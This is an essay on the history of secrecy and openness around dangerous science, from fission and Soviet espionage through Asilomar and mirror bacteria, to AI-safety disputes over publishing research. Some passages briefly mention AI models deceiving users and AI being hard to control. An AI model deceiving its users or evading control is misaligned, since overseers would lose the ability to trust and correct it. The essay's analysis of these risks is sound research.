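A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction would be impossible if the graphite's neutron absorption exceeded 7.8 millibarns, so even after correction the German graphite was barely usable. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any graphite Fermi considered. Bothe's conclusion was therefore correct for the graphite he had, but not for carbon itself. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron a few months later. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but still judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

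The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke (a solid left over from oil refining) in Pennsylvania, and because the government let them take over a manufacturer's production lines to make about 250 tons of graphite. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and didn't have enough coke of any kind for its steel industry.

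The Germans would also have learned less from the secret number than the story implies. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had predicted 3.0 millibarns in 1939, exactly what Fermi measured, and Park and colleagues think Fermi got that answer partly through experimental error. Publication would have suggested to the Germans that Heisenberg was right and their graphite was impure, which Hanle worked out for them in 1941. They might have started looking for purer graphite a year earlier, before the army lost patience. A manager at Siemens, which made the graphite, claimed in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of the purer kind in 1940, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons.

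MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, similarly concludes that the secrecy campaign as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation. The campaign may not have made much difference, though, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

German secrecy may have mattered more. The army handed the work to a civilian ministry in 1942, but the Americans didn't know that and kept racing. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about Szilard and the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, blames this mistake for speeding up a dangerous technology. A German announcement would hardly have helped, since nobody in Washington would have believed it without a way to check.

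### Reading the gap in the journals

Breit's committee kept dangerous papers out of the journals, but it couldn't hide their absence. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had made an important discovery about fission in 1940, noticed that American journals no longer carried new work on nuclear physics. He inferred correctly that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

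The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet spies had supplied better evidence. In October 1941 Moscow received a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says nothing came of it at first, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow. Lavrentiy Beria, head of the secret police, also suspected that information this good was a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

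Beria's suspicion shows that thieves may not trust the knowledge they steal, but anyone with access to a library could check Flerov's evidence. A group that wants to hide its interest in a subject would do better to keep publishing harmless papers on it than to stop publishing.

### Bohr's proposal to tell Stalin

By 1944 Bohr was advising the Manhattan Project and knew that the Allies would probably have a bomb soon. He urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project, without handing over designs, before they used the weapon, and to begin talks on international control while the three countries were still allies. He feared that if the Soviet Union learned of the bomb only when it exploded, it would conclude that its allies had hidden the weapon to dominate the postwar world, and an arms race would follow.

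Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and dismissed the idea. Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to investigate Bohr in case he was leaking information to the Russians. *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022) reviews a report on how the project's scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco accepts the report's more modest lesson, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with.

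In the small model, Bohr's proposal had little downside. It involved strategic information that Stalin largely had already, so *b* would have stayed close to 1. Its benefit might have been to create common knowledge. Stalin knew about the American project, and American officials had some intelligence about his, but the two governments couldn't negotiate over something that neither would mention. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, although a committee of Truman's advisers had recommended saying more.

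Holloway says he agreed with Bohr when he began his book but no longer did when he finished it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him, and was very unlikely to see the bomb as a common threat. An announcement with no offer to share the technology might even have sounded like a threat. Holloway still thinks a frank statement at Potsdam would have been better, because it might have made later relations less poisonous, though this is a much smaller benefit than Bohr hoped for.

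According to Holloway, Moscow and Washington did not discuss what the bomb meant for them from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 until June 1946, when the American negotiator Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect every country and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing bombs before setting up controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed.

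Peierls, drawing on Holloway's research, thought Stalin would have rejected the plan even with a veto, because Stalin suspected it would make the American monopoly permanent. Ignorance of the danger can't explain the failure, because every government had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin turned a small laboratory project into his country's highest priority. The bombing made both sides understand the danger, but it also made the bomb more attractive to a government that didn't have one, and the plans for inspections came only after the race had begun.

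### How much time did the spies save?

After the war, many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought that keeping its science secret was pointless. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes former Manhattan Project scientists who argued that there was "no secret to be kept". The American government disagreed, and in 1946 it passed a law that treated information about nuclear production as secret from the moment it was created. Spies had already given Moscow much of this information, so historians can ask how much keeping it secret helped.

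Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. In August 1949, the Soviets tested their first bomb, which followed that design.

| Source of the estimate | Whose spying | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | Fuchs | One to two years |
| "Some estimates", Federation of American Scientists | Western spies together | About two years |
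| "One recent estimate", History Today | Fuchs | Six months to two years |

Dean gave his figure as an official commenting on a recent scandal, as reported in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Neither the Federation of American Scientists (1994) nor History Today's *Catching Fuchs* describes a direct measurement. These estimates are informed guesses about what would have happened under different circumstances, although they fall in much the same range.

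The Soviet crash programme took four years. If spying saved six months, the programme would otherwise have taken four and a half years, which gives a *b* of about 1.1. If it saved two years, *b* was 1.5. Even detailed designs from inside the Manhattan Project, then, may have sped up the Soviet programme by a factor of no more than 1.5. This figure describes a second country catching up, and spying had no effect on when the first nuclear weapon was built.

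Espionage saved the Soviet Union only a modest amount of time, partly because it lacked uranium more than ideas, and a stolen design couldn't speed up the supply of ore. In August 1945 it didn't know where it would find enough uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, said that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Some estimates credit Fuchs with saving about as much time. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

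The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison, because Peierls's review reports no useful leaks about its design. The United States first tested a full-scale version in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a similar design three years later, in 1955. For the fission bomb, with Fuchs's help, the gap was four years. The comparison isn't a fair test, because Soviet scientists had working laboratories and a nuclear industry by the 1950s, but it suggests that experience and factories mattered at least as much as secrets.

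Spying looked more important at the time because Americans had expected a longer monopoly. According to Houghton, who has studied American nuclear intelligence, the consensus was that the Soviets would not have a bomb before 1953. Peierls wrote that many scientists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war knew better.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies may have leaked nuclear secrets to prevent a war, by quickly creating a balance of power in which neither side could attack safely. It also notes that the West made little use of its nuclear monopoly, which weakens the argument that the leaks made the world safer.

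### A pause on experiments

Biologists faced a similar choice in peacetime, in the 1970s. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in laboratory animals, and a colleague had warned him that the bacteria might infect people.

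In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and other journals. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including any that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

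The biologists held off on experiments instead of withholding papers as the physicists had. The method had already been published and remained in print. The letter even listed the combinations that worried the experts most, which is the attention hazard Bostrom described. Berg's group accepted this risk because they wanted to prevent accidents by well-meaning colleagues, who needed to know what to avoid.

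About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. The scientists replaced the pause with graded rules. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab, and scientists would not do the most dangerous ones at all. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, and other countries adopted similar rules.

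Scientists are generally thought to have kept to the pause, which lasted about seven months. Researchers had to wait several more years to do some experiments, because few universities had laboratories secure enough for them. From the late 1970s, the NIH relaxed the guidelines as researchers found no sign that ordinary recombinant bacteria were harmful.

Agreement was easy because few laboratories were involved, their scientists knew each other, the rules covered specific experiments, and scientists who broke them risked losing their government grants. Scientists also lost little by waiting, because nobody was yet selling anything made with the technique, and those who postponed an experiment could expect their competitors to postpone it too.

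Critics objected that Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, but their government was secretly setting up a programme to use the new biology in weapons. The meeting's agreement about laboratory accidents coordinated people who already wanted to be careful, but it did nothing to stop that programme.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, making public policy in private. The next year, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a board of ordinary residents reviewed it. The board heard evidence for months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions. This suggests that the scientists could have included the public without provoking a ban.

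The rules soon came under commercial pressure. Investors and scientists founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, though companies said they would follow them voluntarily. During the race to copy the insulin gene, a university team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg argued that scientists and the public should agree on rules as early as possible, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field.

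Asilomar is good evidence that publicity can produce a quick agreement. There is little reason to think the agreement prevented a disaster, since the feared accidents now look unlikely. We also can't learn much from it about what scientists would have done if the danger had proved real and the rules had stayed strict for decades.

In a later dispute, the warning came after the experiment. Researchers found a way in 2011 to make a dangerous bird flu virus, H5N1, spread through the air between mammals. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues describe in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* how an American advisory board asked the researchers to remove details from their paper. Leading flu researchers then paused such work for about a year while officials wrote new rules, but *Science* eventually published the paper and the research resumed. The researchers had already made the virus by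 the time the board saw the manuscript, so the only remaining question was who should have access to the dangerous details.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning in *Science* much further ahead of the danger. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) concerns bacteria that don't exist and that the researchers judged nobody could make for at least a decade.

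Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The researchers feared that immune systems, which recognise germs partly by their molecular shapes, might fail to detect it, and that the viruses and other organisms that keep natural bacteria in check couldn't attack it. It might then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

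Some of the people who gave the warning had wanted to build such a cell. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards one and stopped when she learned of the danger. She and others first examined the risk privately with specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, then published the *Science* article with a technical report of about 300 pages. They asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for the work, unless convincing evidence showed it would be safe. They didn't ask to end research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

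The private stage let experts check the argument for errors before anyone raised an alarm. If they had found a fatal flaw, they could have dropped the argument without drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. But a private group can't easily reach every laboratory that might pursue the idea, and each new person it consults makes a leak more likely.

The case against going public is that the warning tells malicious people about a weapon we may have no defence against. They can't use the information today, but they won't forget it, and the work will probably become cheaper. Wasil and colleagues point out that disclosure is irreversible, whereas someone who keeps a secret can still publish later. But waiting isn't entirely reversible either, because in the meantime scientists might have built careers and companies around mirror cells, and opposition to limits would have grown.

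The main argument for publicity is that the people most likely to build the capability were well-meaning scientists who didn't know the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six laboratories were each heading for the capability at a rate of 0.01 a year. A warning persuades five of them to stop but also prompts one hostile group to start working at the same rate. The total rate falls from 0.06 to 0.02 a year, so *b* is one third. All the sharing considered so far left *b* at 1 or raised it, but a warning can lower *b* when most of the people working towards a danger would rather avoid it.

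Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, disputed the warning in *Nature* in 2025, arguing that mirror organisms remain remote and that broad restrictions could stop useful research. Much of the later debate has been about which steps toward a mirror organism to restrict. A limit too close to a living cell would let someone do almost all the work legally and then finish quickly, but one too far away would stop work on medicines to prevent a danger that may never arise.

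In February 2025, researchers, funders and officials discussed mirror life at a meeting in California for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. Further discussions followed at conferences in Paris and Manchester that year. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was set up to support these discussions and has helped to organise them. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image life. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the dangers it considered when setting its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe.

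None of these bodies can stop a determined laboratory, but within about a year of the warning, the scientists closest to the capability had mostly agreed not to pursue it. It is too early to say whether that agreement will last, because it is easy to keep while the capability is impossible and won't really be tested until a laboratory could succeed.

### How far do these cases resemble AI?

| | Who had to agree | Distance from the capability | Commercial value | Rivalry |
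|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–46 | A few laboratories, then great powers | Six years in 1939, none by 1946 | Hopes of nuclear power | Extreme |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Dozens of laboratories, mostly with public money | The technique worked, but the harm was hypothetical | Small at first, large soon after | Mainly scientific |
| Mirror bacteria since 2024 | A few laboratories | At least a decade | Small for whole cells | Low so far |
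| AI | Several large companies and their governments | In dispute | Very large | Strong, between companies and between states |

AI most resembles fission in its rivalry. A laboratory that doubts its competitors will hold back has the same reasons to publish or build that Joliot-Curie had, and governments that suspect each other face the problem Baruch failed to solve. But the physicists of 1939 had no commercial products to protect. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2023 that Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI and that new companies kept joining the field.

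The materials also differ. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design before it had the uranium, and governments can count uranium mines and guard shipments. Wasil and colleagues observe that digital information is much harder to control, because people can copy a file many times before anyone removes it. But training the largest AI models requires many scarce, specialised chips, so a rival that steals a method may still have to wait for hardware. It would wait much less if it stole a copy of a finished model, whereas Fuchs could not have sent Moscow a working bomb.

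The biologists' experience suggests that experts can agree quickly, but AI lacks most of what helped them. Berg could name the experiments he wanted postponed, and Adamala could name an organism. An AI company usually trains one general system, whose useful and dangerous abilities may arrive together. Most AI funding also comes from investors who want products, so a public funder can't enforce a pause by refusing grants, as the NIH could.

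The biggest difference between AI and mirror bacteria is timing. Adamala and colleagues asked people to give up research they had only planned, and the few with such plans could turn to other work. A similar limit on advanced AI would require large companies to slow down a business that already supports them. If Berg was right that rules come too late once companies dominate a field, the easiest time for an AI Asilomar was before about 2020, but the systems were then so weak that most people saw no need for one.

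## How have AI safety researchers argued about speaking openly?

In the years when an AI equivalent of the Asilomar conference would have been easiest, the people most worried about advanced AI disagreed about whether to do their own research in the open. Their argument became public in December 2015, when OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

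OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told an interviewer that they wanted AI to be widespread so that no single company or person could use it to dominate everyone else. The interviewer asked whether this would also empower a villain. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs together would stop the occasional bad actor.

### OpenAI's promise and its critics

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected within a week. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't bother. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that Dr Good would have the advantage, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join him. But if Dr Good publishes everything, Dr Amoral can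 download the design and run it while Dr Good is still testing.

Alexander's argument relied on two assumptions. One was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human intelligence in about a month. The other was that very capable AIs would be hard to control. He accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, since the main question would then be who owned the AIs. Even then, he thought the benefit would be modest, because governments and competitors had restrained powerful companies before.

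No such leap has happened so far. Companies have instead released a series of steadily stronger systems. But Dr Amoral can win without a leap if he trails Dr Good by less time than Dr Good needs for testing.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the first human-level AI would need very large computing resources. He wanted overwhelming public opposition to large, secret AI projects. If he was right about the computing resources, a careless reader couldn't build the AI from published plans alone, and the public could watch the few organisations able to build it. This is a good argument for publishing methods but a weaker one for releasing finished models, which take far less computing power to run than to train.

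Alexander's post also reached OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent it to Musk and warned that making AI open source might be very dangerous. Ilya Sutskever responded to the post with the view described earlier, that OpenAI should share everything at first and less as it got closer to building AI. He added that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court case between Musk and Altman.

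About three weeks after promising openness in public, two of OpenAI's founders privately agreed that it would be temporary. OpenAI (2024) published part of their exchange to defend itself against Musk, who had sued it for abandoning its mission. Hassabis wasn't neutral either. He and Musk had just competed to hire Sutskever, according to Fortune (2023), and a promise to publish helped OpenAI recruit.

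### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Bostrom first circulated his analysis of openness in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017. It was the most careful early attempt to settle the question. He distinguished kinds of openness by what a developer reveals.

| What the developer reveals | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Source code, algorithms and scientific findings | Good in the short term, but may later make the race closer |
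| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Good, provided they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, since they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, since they can build trust |

He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short term, because it would spread useful technology sooner. For the long term, he considered two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who have such an AI to use it for the common good.

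Of the long-term dangers of openness, Bostrom worried more about closer competition between AI developers than about AI arriving sooner. He expected a little more openness to change the arrival date only modestly. But if developers all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up near the front.

Suppose a developer finds the last idea it needs six months before anyone else, and then needs six months to make its AI safe. If it keeps the idea secret, it can do the safety work and still finish first, but if it publishes the idea immediately, it can't pause for that work without letting someone else overtake it. A developer in a close race also risks falling behind if it uses a safety method that makes its AI run much more slowly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose capabilities are public takes only as many precautions as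 its lead allows, and Bostrom worried that publishing methods shrinks that lead.

In Gan's 2026 model, by contrast, companies have little reason to hurry, because they all publish everything at once and none can gain a lead. The two arguments are compatible because Gan assumes that every company publishes, while Bostrom also considered a careful developer whose rivals read its work and continue. Bostrom's case is closer to the decision a single laboratory faces.

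He also doubted Altman's claim that many AIs would keep each other in check. Laboratories that build on the same published code may produce AIs that share a flaw and fail in the same way. And AIs that restrained one another would not necessarily protect people.

Bostrom argued for openness partly because outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capabilities. Developers can measure what their system can do, but they can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, so independent critics would help them more with safety. Openness might also make the race less intense if competitors came to believe that they would share the benefits even if they lost.

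That last benefit depends on a promise that a developer can't easily break. Bostrom noticed that a laboratory could publish freely while advanced AI was far away and stop later. It would lose little by publishing early, since its results would probably have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But openness shouldn't reassure rivals if a company can end it whenever it likes. Sutskever's plan had this weakness, so although it could attract researchers, it couldn't show DeepMind that OpenAI would share an advanced AI.

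Some disagreements about openness would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Almost 1% of people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today may want AI sooner in the hope that it saves many of them. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to accept a delay that makes extinction less likely.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critic applied the concern about close races to OpenAI itself. The critic argued that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, and that OpenAI could help create more competitors, who cared less about safety, by publishing its results. On this view, founding OpenAI did harm regardless of what it published.

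OpenAI's April 2018 charter moved towards Bostrom's position. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Willison found that in the same year OpenAI also removed from its official mission statement a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly. The public needs this strategic information to supervise a developer, and the charter's reasons for publishing less don't obviously apply to it.

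OpenAI also had commercial reasons to publish less. It says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and investors usually want a company to protect what they have paid for. When it released GPT-4 in 2023 without describing how it had built the model, it cited both competition and safety. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, because both led to the same decision.

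### The case for silence

MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, had no product to protect, but in November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) attributes the policy to the kind of work MIRI was doing. It was trying to find clear concepts for problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that researchers couldn't yet state precisely.

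Soares thought nobody could predict where such concepts would lead. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. It makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like that is safe to share. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build a system that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. It could take years to learn which kind of idea MIRI had found, so he thought very long delays before release might be justified.

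He also gave a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers knew that a good idea about alignment might help someone build dangerous AI, so they tended to flinch away from promising thoughts. They reported thinking more freely at private retreats where they agreed not to share what they discussed, but MIRI gave no measure of whether they solved more problems.

Soares also argued that silence would do little harm to other researchers, because almost nobody was using MIRI's early results. This is consistent with the fear that the results could speed up AI only if the ideas were useless at first and became powerful years later, after somebody had refined them. He conceded that the policy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and expected MIRI to face most of these difficulties in full. He added that if AI was already close, theoretical work was less likely to affect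 capabilities in time, which would weaken the case for secrecy.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's experiment with secrecy would at least produce data about its effects. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme behind the secrecy policy had largely failed. This result was hard to interpret because there was no open version of the programme to compare it with. The problems might have been too hard for anyone, or outside criticism might have exposed the mistakes sooner.

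The London company Conjecture tried to turn the same concern into everyday rules. Some of its founders came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models and let anyone download them, and they had found it hard to control sensitive ideas in an open community. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) treats information that could bring AGI sooner as a hazard, and has project leaders and a coordinator decide who may learn about each project. A reader objected that the policy explained who makes the decision but gave those people little help in recognising a dangerous idea, a problem that had also troubled MIRI.

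In 2023, the dispute spread to interpretability, a more conventional field of research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. If they succeed, they might be able to tell whether a model is planning to deceive its users. But understanding why a model works may also help engineers build a better one. Soares supported interpretability research and thought people should worry first about laboratories that openly published ways to make AI more capable. Still, he warned that if the field went well, some of its findings would become too dangerous to share.

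Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers, argued that no single rule could cover the whole field. They suggested comparing how much each finding would help safety with how much it would help capabilities, and showing the riskier ones to a few trusted people first. There was already some evidence that safety research could help capabilities work. In 2022, interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a model that detect a repeated phrase and predict the word that followed it before. Researchers designing two new kinds of language model, H3 and Hyena, soon tested them on tasks based on this discovery. The example shows that safety research can help people build models, but not that it helped much, since neither design replaced the transformer, the standard design at the time.

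In 2024 Tamsin Leake, whose exchange with AtillaYasar appeared earlier, took the most restrictive position, asking people to stop publishing almost any ideas about AI. Leake mainly argued that alignment has to succeed before someone builds a superintelligence, so an idea that helps both safety researchers and builders can still do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety researchers need 20 more years and builders need 22. An idea that saves the researchers one year and the builders two cuts the margin from two years to one.

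Leake expected shared ideas to help AI builders more than alignment researchers, for several reasons. There are far more builders, and they have more money to exploit an idea. Alignment is also harder, and more of its steps must be done in sequence, so extra people and ideas speed it up less. Builders can also improve on a design that is almost a superintelligence, whereas an almost aligned design may still be disastrous. Leake also applied Bostrom's attention hazard to ideas that are already public.

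### What silence would cost

Other safety researchers replied that Leake overestimated how useful their ideas were to AI developers. Laboratories already have more ideas than they can test, and most of those ideas don't work. They lack evidence about which ones do, and they rarely get it from a safety researcher's speculative post. A researcher who ran experiments showing that a new training trick worked would clearly be doing capabilities research, which both sides already agreed not to publish.

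One reply roughly estimated that if builders outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and the two groups are equally able, all the safety researchers together could speed up the builders by less than 10%, even if they switched sides. In the example above, even if silence removed that entire 10%, it would delay the builders only from 22 years to about 24. If silence also halved the speed of safety research, that research would take 40 years instead of 20. Silence would preserve safety research's two-year lead only if it slowed that research by less than about 10%.

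The calculation fails if safety researchers occasionally find something unusually valuable to builders. Critics usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model to give answers people prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it, and it later helped OpenAI turn a program that predicts text into ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the technique's developers, thinks it had only a small effect on the timing of AI, because companies would soon have found it or something similar. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but his argument is the right one to examine because it addresses how much sooner AI advanced than it would have without the researchers' work.

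Silence may harm alignment research more than capabilities research. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can test an idea by training the model and checking its scores, but someone with a theory about how an AI might deceive people often has no such test and depends on colleagues to find mistakes. Alignment researchers who work alone are therefore more likely to pursue a wrong idea for years or repeat work that someone else has already abandoned.

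MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in private because they could still talk to one another, so their experience doesn't support telling individuals to keep quiet. Leake admitted that no system existed for sharing sensitive ideas privately among people at different organisations, and advised researchers to keep such ideas to themselves. A person who follows that advice gets no public criticism and has no trusted group to talk to, and may become too frightened to think at all about how advanced AI would work.

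Secrecy also shuts out independent researchers, who may spend months studying a weakness that the leading companies have already fixed. Some have proposed a private research network in which outsiders would see unpublished work after signing confidentiality agreements. But academics need publications to build their careers, so few might join. Another proposal is for a trusted central body to collect important ideas and decide who may see them. That body would have to judge ideas while they were still vague, and researchers who doubted its judgement would have little reason to send it anything.

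If worried researchers share their evidence only in private, governments and companies can't develop common knowledge of the danger. Leake wanted researchers to withhold some kinds of research, but also wanted to keep telling builders why their plans might fail. People who take such a warning seriously will ask for the evidence, which often includes the kind of research Leake wanted withheld.

MadHatter (2023) made an equally extreme case for openness in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, arguing that nothing can be very dangerous if everybody knows how it works. MadHatter's model was computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and then publish it after about 90 days. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether this should apply to an easy recipe for causing a pandemic. The argument failed because a deadline works only when publication puts pressure on someone who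 can fix the problem. A software company can usually repair its program within 90 days, but nobody can prepare the world for every possible new disease in that time.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

If Leake is right that frightening people about AI also inspires some of them to build it, the people who first warned about AI may have made the problem worse. Critics often accuse Yudkowsky and Bostrom of this, citing mainly the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.

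DeepMind was directly linked to the early warnings. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, already considered advanced AI a serious danger. In 2010 he and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI helped run under its earlier name. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. He had also given money to MIRI, and in 2015 OpenAI listed him among its donors. Alexander observed that year that several people behind OpenAI had read Bostrom and were deeply concerned about the risks.

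In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew firsthand why OpenAI began, but he was also teasing a prominent critic of his company, so his ranking of Yudkowsky's influence is less reliable than his account of OpenAI's origins.

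An older email is better evidence because Altman wrote it privately, before OpenAI existed. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Musk on 25 May 2015 that almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

This helps explain why the warning about mirror bacteria persuaded scientists to stop their work, while warnings about AI helped persuade some people to build it. Adamala and her colleagues could expect the few other interested laboratories to stop too, but Altman thought AI was coming whatever he did, so abstaining seemed only to leave it to Google. A warning is more likely to lead people to build a dangerous technology if they believe that its development can't be stopped and that they would handle it better than their rivals.

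The founders also had other motives. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of his conversations with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in 2016 Musk was extremely anxious about DeepMind winning, and that his colleagues said he worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". This fear is mainly about who would control AI, and someone could have it without reading Yudkowsky. Brockman recalls in *The OpenAI Mission* that progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, convinced him that AGI might arrive in his lifetime. He wanted to increase its benefits and reduce its risks.

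Yudkowsky had not asked for any of this. He has condemned OpenAI's founding and said it destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among people working on AI. That defends his intentions, but someone who publishes a warning is still responsible for considering how people will react to it.

To estimate the effect on timing, we would need to know whether DeepMind and OpenAI would have existed without the warnings, and how soon others would have done the same work. Deep learning's 2012 breakthrough in image recognition had nothing to do with writing about AI risk. Google had its own research group by then, and Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017. This suggests that powerful language models would have come anyway. But OpenAI bet unusually early on making such models much larger, and ChatGPT's success led other companies to spend far more. The warnings may therefore have brought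 the present race forward by some years, or by only a few months if Google or another company was about to make the same bet.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and fear of Google then helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, so without DeepMind there might have been no OpenAI. A small early influence could have grown in this way, or it could have faded as cheaper chips and growing investment drew in other builders. Neither outcome would leave clear evidence, and the people who know most about the founders' motives have been disputing those motives in court.

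Any estimate of the harm the warnings did should also count their benefits. They brought researchers into AI safety and persuaded the leaders of some companies to pay for safety teams. Without them, people who had never considered the danger might have built similar systems a little later. The warnings probably influenced who built advanced AI, but the evidence that they made it arrive much sooner is weak.

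### From private research to public persuasion

In January 2024 MIRI announced a new strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of its research. Its leaders had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

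This reversed how MIRI spent its time. In 2018 Soares had insisted that its alignment research was not a form of outreach, and that too much of the field was already trying to influence people instead of solving the problem. But MIRI didn't change its mind about what to keep secret. In 2018 it withheld ideas that might help somebody build AI. The book explains why its authors expect disaster, which people can understand without learning any new way to build a system. It also proposes making it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI techniques, which would extend a version of MIRI's own restriction to everyone.

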